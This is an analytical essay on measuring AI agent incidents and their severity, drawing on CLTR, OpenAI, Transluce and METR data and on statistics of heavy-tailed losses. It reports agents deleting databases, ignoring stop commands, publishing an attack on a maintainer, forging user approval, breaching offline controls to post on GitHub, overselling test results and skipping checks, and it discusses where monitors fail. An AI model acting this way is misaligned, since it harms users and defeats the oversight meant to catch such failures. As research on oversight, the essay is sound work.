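The review also introduced errors. It split five posts about Replit into five incidents, but two of them describe the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, two describe a single wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several agents. A few such errors among 698 incidents would hardly change the trend, but nobody reviewed the groups of two posts. The study also dates an incident by when somebody posted about it, so an old failure can add to a later month's count. Lemkin's database, for example, was deleted in July 2025, three months before the collection period.

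### What the score measures

The score mostly measures how good the evidence is. Under its instructions, the model should score a well-documented minor incident higher than a dramatic claim with no evidence, and should normally give 0 to a post without a transcript. Seriousness matters at the higher scores, which also require more strategic or more deceptive behavior.

| Score | What it requires | Incidents | Share |
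|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor in scope or not fully credible | 516 | 73.9% |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited behavior, such as one unexpected action | 152 | 21.8% |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step disobedience or notable concealment | 29 | 4.2% |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior | 0 | 0% |

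Nearly 96% of the incidents scored 5 or 6. A trivial incident with a clear screenshot and a worrying one with a poor screenshot can both score 5.

To check the scorer, two experts rated 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70, compared with 0.31 for the MIT tracker's reviewers on severity. The researchers then tested nine language models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed best with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent between runs.

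This is a respectable result, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior. Qualifying posts were very rare in the real collection, so even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, about 370 of the 895 posts counted as qualifying would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts would almost certainly miss the problem. False alarms at a constant rate can't explain the trend, though, because they would grow only as fast as the number of posts, which would hide part of a real increase.

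A scoring model that sees only a post also can't tell how the user had set up the software. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe Yue's agent as "explicitly ignoring" her commands to stop, but it probably carried on because OpenClaw has only a short list of stop phrases. The scoring model was told to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, yet it let this one through despite the fairly mundane explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between failing to follow instructions and pursuing a different goal is blurred.

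### The fivefold rise and what might explain it

The researchers compared the first 32 days with the last 32. The number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, or from about 2 a day to 10, a 4.9-fold increase. Two other counts from X over the same period grew much more slowly:

- Posts that passed the first screening, which mostly discuss AI misbehaving without good evidence, rose 1.7 times.
- Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3 times, or 1.4 times by the calculation in the paper's appendix.

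These baselines make it unlikely that people were simply posting or complaining more about AI, because all three counts should then have risen by similar amounts. The daily count of misbehavior reports grew by about 47% a month over the whole period. In a regression that controls for both baselines, the remaining trend is equivalent to about 27% a month, so general discussion accounts for a good part of the growth but not all of it.

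Neither baseline measures how much people used agents. Users don't post in alarm when an agent behaves well, so a large increase in successful use would barely affect either count. Complaints about AI also cover chatbots and image generators, whose use may have grown far more slowly than that of agents. The OpenClaw framework and several models built for long coding tasks came out during the collection period. If agent runs increased fivefold between October and February, that would be enough to explain the whole rise without any change in the failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use could explain the rise, and that they would need counts of uneventful interactions to estimate how prone models are to scheming.

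Users may also have become better at reporting failures. Fewer than one screened post in 200 reached the threshold, so even slightly better screenshots could push many more posts over it. Coding agents make reporting easier because they leave a written record that users can screenshot or copy. Two stories also spread widely in the last month, one about Yue's inbox and one about the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. The researchers merged retellings of these stories, but if the stories prompted other users to share failures of their own, those would count as new incidents.

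### Harm ratings that nobody has published by month

Under the same prompt, Claude also gave a separate harm rating, based largely on what it took to put things right. Harm was low if routine corrective action was enough, medium if it required an unusual response, such as bringing in specialist help, and high if it was severe, disruptive or needed outside intervention. This rating is much closer to a measure of severity than the 0-to-9 score is.

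The paper gives no monthly breakdown of either rating and doesn't publish the totals for harm. The rise from 65 to 319 is therefore a rise in frequency, and incidents may have become worse, become milder or stayed the same.

Monthly scores would be of limited help because only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. If these made up the same share of incidents every month, about three would fall in the first month and 14 in the last, so a few doubtful classifications could create or remove a trend. Monthly harm ratings would be more useful, but the two experts checked only the scheming score, so the accuracy of the model's harm ratings is unknown. The prompt also defines seven harm levels, from none to catastrophic, but lets the model choose from only five, which removes "catastrophic" and the distinction between low and very low. It has no field for autonomy, so even accurate harm ratings wouldn't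 show whether more autonomous systems did more damage.

In their summary, the researchers judge that most of the harm was limited, mild or easy to recover from, which they attribute to agents working mainly with code and data, where backups exist. The exceptions include a Claude Code agent that deleted a company's entire live infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. In another case, someone asked for a small sum from an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency treasury. The agent transferred about $270,000 worth of tokens, and the price fell 60%. The researchers describe the request as social engineering, which makes this case closer to an attack than to misbehavior by a deployed system.

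They also list the Kiro incident as a 13-hour outage of "AWS infrastructure", although Amazon says it affected one billing tool in one region. Harm ratings based on users' posts could be overstated in the same way, particularly when the user posts before finding out whether the data is recoverable.

X is also a poor source for evidence of the worst harm that AI products may have done. Its users lean toward technology professionals, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. Thongbue Wongbandue believed he was visiting a real woman, so he would not have posted a screenshot about a misaligned chatbot. The most severe case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss, a murder-suicide, involves allegations in a lawsuit that Reuters had reported.

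### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The one incident that scored 8 began in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Willison (2026) notes that matplotlib had labeled the task "Good first issue", meaning that it suited newcomers. Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, closed the agent's request because only human contributors could take on that task, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

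The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post named him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent also submitted its code again under a different persona.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. In a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh writes that the owner called the agent a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The isolation protected the owner's personal data but not the people the agent dealt with. The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why, which makes this a tolerated failure by an individual.

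Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the agent's own misaligned strategy is a better explanation than malicious instructions. Their main evidence is that the standing instructions the owner shared did not explicitly call for such behavior. But the owner is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack. Instructions can also encourage an agent to be combative without mentioning blog posts.

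The case was strategic, since the agent took several steps to get its code accepted, but it wasn't very covert, since the agent itself sent Shambaugh the link. It harmed one man's reputation, and he could answer publicly. Judging by the report's own examples of harm, the deleted student submissions and the $270,000 transfer were more harmful, yet neither scored above 7. That is reasonable for a score designed to find scheming, but ranking the 698 incidents by score wouldn't rank them by severity.

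The episode does show that an agent's failure can affect a stranger without access to anyone's database, since crabby-rathbun needed only an account and a website. A more conventional AI failure then added to the harm. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guesses that a chatbot made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. This second failure involved the lowest level of autonomy, and the false quotations were published because nobody checked the chatbot's output.

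### The Loss of Control Observatory's later counts

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes CLTR's August 28 update. The observatory counted 306 incidents in July, nearly double the 158 in June, and had identified 1,664 by August 9. The daily rates give a different impression from the headlines about doubling.

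| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

If the observatory kept its method the same, the incident rate in July was roughly back at the level of February and March. The 30 days to August 7 set a new record, slightly above March's peak of 10.5 incidents a day. If the 47% monthly growth in the original study had continued, July would have had around 60 incidents a day.

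Use of agents presumably kept growing through the spring, so a flat count could mean that each run had become less likely to produce a reportable failure. It could also mean that users had stopped posting failures that no longer surprised them. The July increase is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion that month, and the news may have prompted people to look for similar behavior and report it.

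Some of the coverage suggests that the incidents are also getting worse. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions "worsening deception and misalignment", and Eastern Eye reports researchers' warning that deceptive and misaligned actions are becoming more common. Both describe how the systems behaved, not how much damage they did. Sina and Antipov both report that most of the incidents caused no major harm.

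The most worrying new examples involve forged consent. Sina describes agents that inserted fake user messages into a conversation, or copied a user's writing style to write an instruction to delete a folder of source code. In the original study, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website's deployment, acted on it, and then told the user that they had written it. This could be deception, or the model could have been continuing the conversation by writing the user's next turn. Either way, approval given only as text in the conversation is a weak safeguard, because the agent can write that text. A confirmation button in separate software, which the agent cannot press, would be much harder to forge.

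## Failures counted against use: developers' logs and METR's incident grades

The main limitation of CLTR's count on X is that it has no denominator. The companies that run the agents are better placed to supply one because their logs can record every run, including uneventful runs and those with failures the user never noticed.

Logs also have problems. There are millions of runs to search, so another AI model usually has to find the failures, and the company that holds the logs decides which figures to publish.

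### OpenAI's count of alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on the coding agents its own employees use. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the company's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming.

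If "tens of millions" means 10 million and each conversation was one run, there was one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, or 0.01%. At 50 million runs, there was one per 50,000. The rate of real failures could be lower, because many alerts came from tests, or higher, because the monitor presumably missed some failures. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not. This is a weak check, because a failure that both the employees and the monitor missed would appear in neither list.

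OpenAI's alert levels also describe how badly the agent behaved, not how much damage it did, so a run with a moderate alert may have caused no damage. The published figures don't include how many runs lost data or money.

### What a count of zero allows

The absence of any highest-level event sounds like the most reassuring of these figures. Suppose each run has the same small probability *p* of such an event, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *N* runs is

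**(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)**

If the true rate of an event is above about 3/N, the chance of seeing none in N trials is less than 5%. Under the rule of three, statisticians therefore use 3/N as a rough upper limit on a rate when they have seen no events.

| Runs monitored | Moderate alerts, if there were 1,000 | Highest-level events per billion runs that a count of zero allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 runs | up to 300 |
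| 30 million | 1 in 30,000 runs | up to 100 |
| 90 million | 1 in 90,000 runs | up to about 33 |

The true rate could also be zero. But 10 million uneventful runs would not rule out almost one highest-level event a day at a service that handled a billion runs a year. It would take about three billion uneventful runs to show that the rate was below one in a billion.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses nothing, that runs don't influence each other, and that the models and their permissions stay the same.

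### What the monitor misses

In the system card for GPT-5.5, a safety document published in April 2026, OpenAI reported tests of its monitor, which rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. Staff had labeled 21 real internal transcripts as level 3. The monitor rated each one ten times, and 97.6% of those ratings were 3 or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a 3 or higher 69% of the time. It also caught nearly all the staged misbehavior in two test sets.

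The monitor did much worse with unfamiliar misbehavior. OpenAI removed the description of one category at a time from the monitor's instructions, then ran it on examples of that category. It still rated 95% of level-3 traffic at 2 or higher, but rated less than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably miss most of the serious failures of a new kind. OpenAI is developing further stages to bring unusual cases to reviewers' attention.

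If a monitor catches only a share *r* of the events, the upper limit rises to 3/(rN). For 10 million runs, a monitor that caught half of the events would raise the limit from 300 to 600 events per billion runs. For the highest level, *r* is unknown because OpenAI has no real examples on which to test the monitor. Even the 21 level-3 transcripts can include only failures that somebody had already found.

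In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling alert rate is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody also tests the monitor.

### Changing models and changing conditions

OpenAI also tried to compare its models on similar work. It gave GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 the opening parts of real internal coding sessions to continue, and simulated the replies of outside tools so that neither model could affect live systems. Another copy of GPT-5.4 Thinking could tell the real sessions from the simulated ones only 52.5% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

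The monitor rated 0.01% of each model's continuations at level 3 and none at level 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often at the lower levels, for example by acting when the user was only asking questions. The March rate for 10 million runs was also 0.01%, but the units differ because here the monitor rated only the last turn of each continuation.

The next two models moved in opposite directions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though the absolute rates remained low. OpenAI's level 3, as quoted by the security vendor NeuralTrust, covers behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. In one real incident, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a destructive cleanup on machines the user had not named. The incident resembles the PocketOS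 deletion much more than a scheming AI, and it suggests that level 3 covers many of the failures that matter most to customers.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been flagged at GPT-5.5's rate of 0.01%, it would have received only about five flags, and a fall to two or three could easily happen by chance. Its rate was higher, so chance is a less likely explanation. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, among the limitations of its alignment results.

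According to OpenAI, a model built for long tasks often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the controls that were supposed to keep it offline, then instead followed a public benchmark's instructions and submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not undo it. Tens of millions of uneventful runs by models that usually stop at restrictions are poor evidence of how a more persistent model will behave.

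None of the assumptions held in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was unreleased, a shared message board linked the runs, and the tests left out the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The intrusion doesn't contradict the March count, which covered employees' coding work, but it shows that the upper limit from that count can't be applied to other models, permissions and monitoring arrangements, even within one company.

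### An outside count of coding sessions

Outsiders can calculate a rate when users make their sessions public. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the research group's own work. It looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a misleadingly good picture of the work, such as claiming that tests passed when nobody ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 classified the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then generated a case against each "severe" verdict before upholding or rejecting it.

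| Behavior | SWE-chat, any | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own, any | Transluce's own, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe rates in SWE-chat are nearly 200 times OpenAI's 0.01%. The two groups defined serious misbehavior differently, and Transluce judged whole sessions while OpenAI judged single turns in a simulation. The models, users and judges differed too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which company's agents behave better, but it shows how much a "rate of serious misbehavior" depends on the definition.

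The rate also depends heavily on individual users. One person's sessions contained 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, almost half. Transluce suggests that this user had written unusually explicit review rules, which gave the agent more rules to break. Leaving out those cases would cut the rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Many coding sessions require no review, so the agent can't skip one, and a user with stricter safeguards can therefore appear to have a worse agent.

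Even if the 0.0% for Transluce's own sessions means no cases at all, the sample is too small to show that the true rate is as low as OpenAI's level-3 rate. For 3,671 sessions, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 0.08%, eight times OpenAI's rate.

Transluce comes closer than OpenAI to measuring damage, because it counts a case as severe if the consequences were significant, such as untested code going live or a deletion that is hard to reverse. But it also counts flagrant behavior as severe. In one session, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent wrote a document listing decisions the user had supposedly made, and the confused user asked where the answers had come from. Transluce rated this severe only for flagrancy, because the false record was easy to undo. If the severe rate rose, a reader would need separate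 rates for the two criteria to know whether agents were doing more damage or only behaving more flagrantly.

Transluce also warns that transcripts contain limited information about severity. Without the full codebase, its researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. Transluce advises against comparing models on these data because people used different models for different tasks.

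### METR's 44 graded incidents

METR has graded individual incidents instead of estimating a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases occurred in real use. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its models behave.

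METR scores each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, for example by using resources it was not meant to use (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier according to how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing or for someone to reliably discover the deception.

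In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

METR collected these cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. The numbers can't give a failure rate, because METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating but included only the ones it found most interesting after a quick review. It also can't rule out much more severe incidents that the companies failed to report or catch. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information.

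A scale based on oversight ranks failures very differently from one based on damage. Cursor's agent did not hide its deletion of the PocketOS database, and a working approval step would have shown the command to a person before it ran. The incident would therefore score low for deception, however much trouble it caused the rental companies. An agent that lied convincingly about a practice exercise could score much higher without harming anyone. METR's collection, like CLTR's count, would probably leave out the loss of Anuraag Gupta's files.

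METR chose its scale to study whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. How hard an agent is to catch matters a great deal for that question, while the damage in a particular case may depend mostly on which permissions the agent happened to have. If METR's grades rose over several years, that would be evidence that people needed stronger oversight to control agents, but it would not show that failures had become more harmful.

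### How much autonomy users grant

None of these counts relates failures to how much autonomy the agents had. The best published evidence on autonomy in ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months.

The typical user left the agent alone for no longer than before, but the most ambitious users left it alone for far longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If long unattended runs produce the worst failures, the worst incidents could become more severe while the typical one stayed the same.

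The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed, along with better models. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Time is also an imperfect measure, since a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in fewer minutes.

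Anthropic's figures for its customers' agents are broader but harder to interpret. About 73% of the agents' actions appeared to have a human in the loop. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible included actions such as emailing a customer, so most of them may have been harmless. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, or link a customer's separate requests into one session. If an agent made 50 harmless changes and then one disastrous deletion, any of those actions that were sampled would appear unrelated.

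Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks instead at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The average prompt set off about ten actions, and some set off more than 100. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions and novices' to about five. Running the commands that wiped Lemkin's and Crane's databases was a decision about how to carry out the work, which users mostly leave to the agent.

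During those months, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, also grew from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27%. These price estimates are coarse, but more valuable work is another possible cause of more severe failures. If people give agents more valuable work, each failure could do more damage even if the agents make the same mistakes under the same supervision.

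Both studies cover only Anthropic's models, and the second excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody takes part in the conversation while the agent works. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Agents presumably also have the most autonomy there, so the second study leaves out the sessions most relevant to the question.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a method that scores the code controlling an agent against a taxonomy, without running the agent or needing usage data. An investigator could use this to rate the agent in a particular incident if the code was available. But the code shows only what a setup permits, so the score would be the same whether a user who turned on automatic approval watched every step or left the agent unattended.

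## How a trend in severity could be measured

No public source combines a severity score, the autonomy an agent had at the time and a count of ordinary runs. A study that collected all three could test whether failures become more severe as autonomy increases. It would also have to account for uneven losses, because a few enormous failures can make severity appear to rise when it is steady.

### One event, scored the same way every year

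The study would first need to define a single event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. Nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, or whether a failure that recurs across many deployments counts once or many times. The login flaw that Lovable's coding agent put into more than 170 apps could be one large event or more than 170 small ones. Counting it once per app would raise the number of incidents and lower their typical severity, although the harm is the same.

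A workable rule is to count everything that follows from a single cause as one event, until somebody fixes the cause or the harm stops. The number of apps, agents or victims then counts toward the event's size. Under this rule, the Lovable flaw and the Hugging Face intrusion are each one event, although about 700 agents took part in the intrusion. Other rules would also work, as long as the same rule is used for the whole series.

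Each event needs one score for the harm that occurred and another for the harm that could plausibly have followed. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, but the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm that happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but that no such system is widely used for AI.

The PocketOS deletion shows what a full record might look like.

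| Field | What to record | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | What somebody actually suffered | About two days of disruption |
| Potential harm | What would probably have followed without luck or a backup | Permanent loss of three months of bookings |
| Reach | Who bore the harm | Rental companies and their customers |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone undid it, how and when | Apparently in full, from an off-site copy |
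| Time to intervene | Time between the first visible sign and the loss | None after the request |
| Autonomy exercised | Steps since a person last checked, and whether anyone was watching | Unknown, because Crane did not say whether Cursor asked for approval |
| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and how it got access | A token with full powers, found in an unrelated file |
| Model and version | The exact system involved | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor |

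Researchers should keep the magnitude of each harm in its own unit, such as hours of outage or dollars, so that they can look for a trend within each kind of harm.

The people who score harm should not know how autonomous the system was. Otherwise a dramatic story about an unattended agent could raise the severity score and create a false link between autonomy and severity. They should also score every event at the same point, say 90 days after it became public, so that early accounts such as Crane's first post don't decide the score.

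### What investigators would need from the developer

Filling in most of the fields on autonomy and permissions requires records that journalists never see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what a report on an agent incident should contain and what records companies should keep in case an investigator asks for them.

The incident report would list the exact model and system version, the tools the agent had and the actions each tool allowed. It would also include the activity log with sensitive details removed. Companies would keep the complete log, including the model's written reasoning, and a record of every change to the system. They would also record how the agent got access to each tool, for instance with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it created itself. These access records would have distinguished the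 PocketOS deletion, in which the agent found a key, from the Kiro outage, in which the agent used its operator's role.

The proposal is about finding causes. It includes no severity score and no count of total use, so a study of trends would have to add both.

Companies also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. A 30-day limit would remove evidence of slow, private harms, such as those alleged in the chatbot lawsuits, much more often than evidence of a deleted database, because the database's owner notices at once. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

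### Why a new worst case proves little

Suppose the severity of failures follows the same distribution every year, so that nothing is getting worse. There will still be a worst incident, and it has to fall in some year. If all the incidents come from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst, so

**chance that the worst incident falls in a given year = that year's incidents ÷ all incidents so far**

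Even if severity did not change, the worst failure would be more likely to fall in a year with more incidents. The AI Incident Database has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, so the chance that the worst of the 595 fell in 2025 would be 362/595, or 61%. In the CLTR count on X, 319 of the 698 incidents came in the last 32 days of the five months, so the chance that the worst one fell in that last fifth of the period would be about 46%.

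Krug's *Records in a changing world* derives this rule and applies it to events whose number grows at a steady rate. The chance of a new record each year then settles at (a − 1)/a, where a is the yearly growth factor. If the number of incidents kept growing by 55% a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, more than one year in three would keep setting a new record for the worst incident, even if the systems did not change.

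The same reasoning can produce evidence of a real change. According to *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), the statistician Yang used it in 1975 to ask whether a growing number of athletes could explain how often sports records fell. Krug adds that Yang put the growth at about 8% between one Olympics and the next, which was too slow to account for the records, so something else had to be improving the results. For AI failures, the equivalent finding would be several years in which records occurred much more often than expected from the number of failures.

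Counting record losses is a weak test for rising severity. Krug found that if losses have a very heavy tail, a steadily widening distribution produces few extra records, because the old extremes are so hard to beat. Suppose the same number of failures occurs each year for ten years, and the tail is so heavy that a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare. With no trend, about 2.9 of the ten years would set a record, counting the first. If the typical loss instead grew tenfold over the decade, about 4.0 would, a difference too small to detect reliably from one decade of data.

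### Heavy tails and the size of the largest loss

The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is a power law, in which the probability density of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the expected size of the largest of n such losses grows roughly as

**n^(1/(α − 1))**

With an exponent of 2.5 and a smallest possible loss of $100, the formulas give these figures.

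| | 1,000 failures | 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $159 | $159 |
| Average loss in the long run | $300 | $300 |
| Expected largest loss | about $27,000 | about $124,000 |

With ten times as many failures, the expected worst case is more than four times as large, while the typical failure stays the same. When the power-law exponent is 2 or less, the long-run average is infinite, and any average calculated from a sample will fluctuate widely as more data arrive. The median doesn't have this problem, so it is the better measure of a typical incident.

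Nobody has fitted a distribution to losses from AI failures, so the exponent of 2.5 is only an illustration. But data breaches are similar enough to AI failures to show how the problem works in practice.

### The precedent of data breaches

In the mid-2010s, reports by security companies and several famous thefts of personal data gave the impression that data breaches were becoming much larger. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested this on 2,253 publicly known US breaches from 2005 to September 2015, each with an estimated number of records exposed.

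One study of data breaches fitted models in which the typical size of a breach could rise, fall or curve over time, and penalized each model for added complexity. The best model had no trend. The median stayed at 383 records for accidental exposures and 3,141 for malicious ones, and the daily number of breaches did not change either. Because many small breaches could hide a change among the large ones, the study repeated the test on breaches of 500,000 records or more, and again found no trend. The largest breach in the data, 130 million credit card numbers, dated from 2009.

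They also simulated how much the number of exposed records would vary from year to year without any trend in the underlying process. An industry report had announced a 493% rise in exposed records between 2012 and 2013, which fell to 282% after the size of one breach was corrected from 200 million records to 3.1 million. In the simulations, a 282% rise occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year changes.

The study covers only breaches that became public. Two breaches in the final year, at the health insurer Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison, were so large that only about 1% of the model's simulations produced both in one year. The study could not determine whether this was bad luck or the start of a change. The data stop in 2015, so they don't show what has happened to breaches since.

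The severity of data breaches can also be measured by the number of records exposed, while AI failures have no such common unit. Otherwise, the method would work well for AI failures. A researcher could fit the full distribution of severity for each kind of harm, test the largest events separately, and simulate how severity would vary without a trend before calling a bad year unusual.

### How many failures a trend needs

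The spread of the data-breach sizes gives a rough idea of how much data a similar study of AI failures would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the median had changed by a factor r between two periods, the number of failures needed in each period is about

**n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ (ln r)²**

where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of the losses. For malicious breaches Edwards and colleagues' estimate implies a σ² of about 10.8. With that value, detecting a doubling takes about 350 failures in each period, and detecting a tenfold rise takes about 32.

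The Agent Incident Registry lists 38 failures over more than four years in which a generative AI system took the action and no attacker was involved. If AI losses vary as much as breach sizes do, the public record has too few such failures to show even a tenfold change in the median loss from one year to the next.

### Comparing the same agent with and without approval

The clearest way to test whether autonomy makes failures more severe would be to give the same model the same tasks and vary only whether a person has to approve its actions. Separately varying what the model is allowed to do would distinguish the effect of autonomy from the effect of permissions.

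Researchers could model an experiment on the PocketOS deletion by building a fake company with a staging environment, a mismatched credential, and a key in an unrelated file. Half the runs would require approval for each command. The key would have full powers in half of the runs with approval and half of those without, and narrow powers in the rest. If Amazon's argument about Kiro is right in general, losses would depend on the key's powers and hardly at all on approval. If autonomy matters by itself, runs without approval would do more damage even when the key's powers were the same.

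The approvers would have to be real people who had already approved dozens of harmless requests, because approvers who were new to the task and still suspicious would make approval look more effective than it is. ImpossibleBench shows that such comparisons are feasible: GPT-5 cheated much less when it had a way to turn to a human.

Researchers need to stage dangerous situations because serious failures are rare. If they happen in one run in 10,000, collecting 350 for a single setting would take 3.5 million ordinary runs. But a staged test measures potential rather than actual harm, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in real use.

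Researchers should compare harm per run as well as severity per failure, because approval changes which failures remain. Suppose 100 failures occur without approval, of which 90 cost $100 each and 10 cost $10,000 each, for an average of $1,090. If approvers catch 80 of the small, obvious failures and none of the large, subtle ones, the average rises to $5,050. This makes approval look dangerous, even though total harm falls from $109,000 to $101,000.

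### Using real changes in permissions

Companies often change what AI agents are allowed to do, and each change could serve as an experiment. Comparing losses before and after a change, such as Replit's read-only connection or Railway's 48-hour delay, takes far fewer resources than building a simulated company.

Comparing severity before and after a safeguard is introduced can easily mislead, because companies usually tighten safeguards just after an unusually bad failure, and the next period will tend to be milder whether or not the safeguard works. A new model released in the same month could also account for a change. A company could avoid both problems by first giving the safeguard to a random half of its customers and comparing their failures with those of the other half. The change logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep would supply the dates of safeguard and model changes.

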